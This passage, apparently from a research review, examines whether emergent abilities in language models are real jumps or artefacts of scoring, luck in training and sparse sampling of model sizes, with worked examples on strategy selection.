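The argument also explains how chain-of-thought can switch from harmful to helpful without any sudden change in the model. Suppose models of every size solve 5% of a set of five-step problems by answering directly. With chain-of-thought, they solve 3% at 50% accuracy per step and 8% at 60%. Chain-of-thought therefore overtakes direct answering at about 55% accuracy per step, even though its success rate rises smoothly.

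Smooth underlying improvement can still have sudden practical effects. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so a developer may reasonably care only whether the whole answer is correct. But if the underlying improvement is smooth, researchers have a better chance of predicting when models will produce useful results.

### Jumps that remain after rescoring

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, argues that changing the score does not remove every jump, because discontinuities remain on tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps, which divides the range of scores by a typical step between neighbouring models. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10, which gives 8.5. This is below the cut-off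 for a jump, even though the last step is 70 points.

Real thresholds exist for some tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a model cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, the successive stages of its computation. A shallower model fails however the task is scored. This does not show that a threshold explains any particular ability of a large language model, which has dozens of layers. Writing out intermediate steps also loosens the limit, because the model can spread its work over many tokens.

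Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for the threshold in pretraining loss instead of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

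On eight tasks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it and two sets of exam questions), the models did no better than guessing until their loss dropped to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11% (e^−2.2 ≈ 0.11). Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, so a small model trained for long enough could outscore a larger one whose training stopped early.

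The threshold also appeared when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, which is evidence against the view that scoring creates every jump. The result was less clear with the Brier score, which started to improve before the models reached the threshold. Du and colleagues doubt that this early improvement reflects greater ability, since a model that is guessing can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident.

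Scores stopped being flat at 2.2 and then climbed gradually instead of jumping. The 2.2 figure applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't be used to rank the models in StyleBench.

### Moving the threshold with training

Snell, Wallace and colleagues used the same kind of bend to make predictions. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), they described a model's score with the formula

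score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast the score rises after that. They took partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on GSM8K or on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. Fine-tuning moved the starting point E to weaker models, and more training examples moved it further.

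The researchers fitted a curve to these shifts and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Using only models that still scored at chance when prompted, they predicted the loss at which prompted models would start to succeed to within 0.1 units on all four tasks they tried. In some cases the prediction held for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

By the strict definition of emergence, an ability that researchers can predict in this way is not emergent, even if it seems to arrive suddenly. The prediction requires evidence from fine-tuning, because the small models' prompted scores are flat. Snell and colleagues also assume that the curve has a bend and estimate where it is, so a good fit does not rule out a smoother curve.

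Researchers could apply this method to strategy selection by fine-tuning several weak models to choose a strategy, with different numbers of examples, and estimating how strong a model would have to be to choose well without fine-tuning. This would work only if weak models can learn to choose when given enough examples. The previous section described some evidence that models of 4 billion parameters can.

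### Luck in training

Developers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. But the result depends partly on chance, since the weights start at random values and the training text arrives in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues studied how the seed affects apparent jumps in ability as models grow.

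In one study, researchers trained hundreds of very small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that managed the longer sums and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method had not created them. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. With some random seeds, performance rose abruptly with size, while with others it rose in a nearly straight line.

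Training only one model at each size can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose the chance of acquiring a skill is 30% at one size and 70% at a larger one. With one run at each size, there is a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance that the small model fails and the large one succeeds, so that the skill seems to appear between the two sizes. There is also a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of the opposite result, which would suggest that models lose the skill as they grow.

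Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. Single-layer models never solved the longer sums, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But most runs succeeded only in models well above that minimum, so the size at which a skill usually appears can be much larger than the size it requires.

In a test on larger models, researchers reset the last part of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's copies split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other at least 25%, the level of guessing. All of the larger model's copies scored about 25% or more, as did all of the smaller model's copies when the questions made up more than 20% of the mix. The near-zero copies had failed to learn to answer with a letter, so the apparent jump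 in knowledge was mostly an improvement in following the answer format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tracked individual skills during the training of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The timing of this jump varied widely between seeds. It came earlier on average in larger models, and in some of the smaller ones it never happened. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters.

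The cause seems to lie in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version of the model just after the jump into the version just before it, and the earlier version recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that something inside the model changes abruptly during training. In larger models, the change happens earlier and is more likely. The skills are also tiny compared with solving a mathematics problem. A real reasoning task may combine hundreds of them, learned at different times, so its overall score could rise smoothly.

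Other recent work on sudden change is less conclusive. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point. A scoring threshold cannot explain that, but the measures describe the text a model writes, not whether it reasons well. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with a sudden transition but covers too few models to confirm one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, uses "phase transition" for any shift in the quality of a model's behaviour, abrupt or not.

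### Small reasoning models today

The 10-billion-parameter threshold for chain-of-thought no longer holds. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo et al., November 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that scores 94.01% on the 2026 AIME. Four years earlier, PaLM scored 56.9% on much easier school problems with 540 times as many parameters.

Other models have had similar results to Limite. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) presents VibeThinker-1.5B, which cost less than $8,000 to develop and beat DeepSeek's R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on the 2025 AIME. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that the model's successor scored 97.1% on the 2026 AIME with the help of an additional method called CLR.

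These scores show that small models can reason well, but not how much they depend on reasoning step by step. Step-by-step reasoning greatly raised Qwen3-4B's AIME score in Liu and colleagues' tests. In Ghoshal and colleagues' programming tests, it helped a 1.5-billion-parameter base model but hurt the tuned version.

Training seems to matter far more than size among models of about 4 billion parameters. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the 2024 AIME, while Google's similarly sized Gemma-3-4B solved 13.3%. The AIME has only 30 problems, but chance can't easily explain a difference of 18 solved against 4. Allowing eight attempts per problem raised Qwen's score to 80.0% and left Gemma's unchanged, so Gemma's low score was not just bad luck on the first attempt.

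Size still matters for knowledge. VibeThinker-3B scored 72.9% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, but trailed the strongest large models. Limite is also a specialist, trained mainly on mathematical text and only lightly on following instructions, so it might do poorly if asked to pick a strategy from a list.

Wei and colleagues were probably right about the models of 2022, apart from the exact threshold, but such thresholds can change with training methods. A finding that models below 10 billion parameters cannot choose a strategy might also hold only for models trained in a particular way.

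### Two sizes and 41 models

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) argues that growth triggers phase transitions in how models reason. The study had Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B write chains of thought on questions about law, science, mathematics and programming. Anderson recorded the models' hidden states and counted the independent directions needed to capture 95% of the variation among those states.

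For law, the count fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, which Anderson calls crystallization. For mathematics it stayed at 501, and for science it fell from 237 to 235. In programming, the hidden states formed two clusters in the smaller model and five in the larger one. Anderson suggests that the clusters are different approaches to programming, and that the larger model recognises the type of problem and selects among them. If so, this would be a sign that strategy selection improves with size.

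The fall from 501 to 274 does not establish a sudden transition, because two points can fit either a steady decline or a jump. A steady decline here means that the count falls by the same amount each time model size is multiplied by the same factor. The table shows the counts expected at 14 and 33 billion parameters under each pattern.

| | 8 billion | 14 billion | 33 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
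| Steady decline | 501 | 442 | 353 | 274 |
| Jump between 14 and 33 billion | 501 | 501 | 274 | 274 |

Only the two middle columns differ, and Anderson has no models there. Anderson acknowledges in the paper's limitations that the data can't distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression, but still presents a transition as the finding in the summary and conclusion. The two models also come from different Llama releases, so they differ in more than size.

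Another problem is that Anderson's methods section defines the count using only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The count therefore describes how the model represents the questions, but provides little evidence of how its reasoning unfolds. The programming clusters come from the same point, so they may be types of question rather than approaches to solving them.

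Three of the counts are also suspiciously identical, at 501 for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both models. The ratio of this count to the same count within a single reply is 9.82 in all three cases, but the discussion gives it as about 1.1 for law in the smaller model. A limit built into the calculation could produce these identical values. If so, the true counts might be higher, and the matching counts for mathematics would be weak evidence that mathematics did not change.

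In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) compared far more models, 41 from five families, but tested a different ability. They gave each model 192 passages. In a typical one, John puts a book in a box, and someone moves it to a basket, either while John is watching or while he is away. The researchers checked whether each model gave a higher probability to "box" or "basket" as the place where John thinks the book is.

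Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the relationship was loose. Parameter count, the amount of training text and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variation. The best model had 13 billion parameters and beat models more than twice its size. It scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing.

This looks like a gradual improvement, but Trott and colleagues fitted only a straight line. With 41 models, they could also have tested whether a step or a bend fits better. They report that only 14 of the models showed a statistically significant sensitivity to what John knew. This yes-or-no result alone might suggest that some models have the ability and others lack it, even though the same data fit a gradual slope.

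### From a smooth change to a sudden verdict

The usual test of strategy selection also gives a yes-or-no result, because it asks whether a model's own choices beat the best fixed strategy. In the invented example with two types of problem and two strategies, suppose the model picks the right strategy with probability q on both types. It then solves the following shares of the problems:

Type A: 80q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 30q

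Type B: 70q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 30q

The problems are split evenly between the two types, so the overall score is the average, 45 + 30q percent. The best fixed strategy scores 60%.

| Probability of the right choice (q) | Score | Beats the best fixed strategy? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54% | No |
| 0.4 | 57% | No |
| 0.5 | 60% | Equal |
| 0.6 | 63% | Yes |
| 0.7 | 66% | Yes |

Each increase of 0.1 in q adds three points, with no abrupt change at q = 0.5. But a researcher who reported only whether choosing helped would see a benefit in larger models and none in smaller ones.

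The point at which a model appears to gain the ability depends on the problems as well as the model. When 90% of the problems in the example are type A, the score is 49 + 30q and has to beat 76%, so choosing helps only if q is above 0.9. A model with q = 0.8 would therefore seem to have the ability on the balanced set but not on this one.

The best evidence so far that larger models choose better comes from comparing each model with its best fixed strategy. GPT-3.5 did worse than its best fixed strategy, while GPT-4 did better. In HRBench, the smaller Qwen3.5 models also did worse and the larger ones better. Either a gradual or a sudden improvement in q would produce both results.

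Researchers would need to measure q directly in models of several sizes to tell them apart. The example below shows two invented families of four models each, ordered by size, on the balanced problem set.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual: q | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gradual: score | 55.5% | 58.5% | 61.5% | 64.5% |
| Sudden: q | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
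| Sudden: score | 57% | 57% | 66% | 66% |

In both families, choosing hurts the two smaller models and helps the two larger ones. Between the second and third models, the score rises by 3 points in the gradual family and 9 in the sudden one. With 500 problems, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 3 points, so the scores barely distinguish the two cases. Between the same two models, q changes by 10 percentage points in the gradual family and 30 in the sudden one, a difference that would be easy to detect with 500 problems.

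Even q can exaggerate a change if the model always uses the strategy with the highest probability. When the probability of the right strategy for a problem rises from 45% to 55%, the model's choice switches from always wrong to always right, as happens in multiple-choice grading. Recording the probabilities, π(s | x), avoids this.

In a real jump, the probability that models give to the right strategy would stay flat over several sizes of one model family, then rise steeply between two neighbouring sizes. It would have to rise on both types of problem, because a model that only changed which strategy it favoured would improve on one type and get worse on the other. Each strategy's success rate would also have to stay about the same between those two sizes, because otherwise the right choice itself might have changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks for any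 claim of emergence, including whether the jump still appears with a different score, subset of problems or prompt.

The jump would also have to appear in repeated training runs, since a single failure at one size could be bad luck. Training whole models many times would cost too much, but researchers could reset and retrain the last part of each model, as Zhao and colleagues did. The strongest evidence would be a mechanism, such as an attention pattern in the larger models that makes a smaller model choose well when researchers copy it in.
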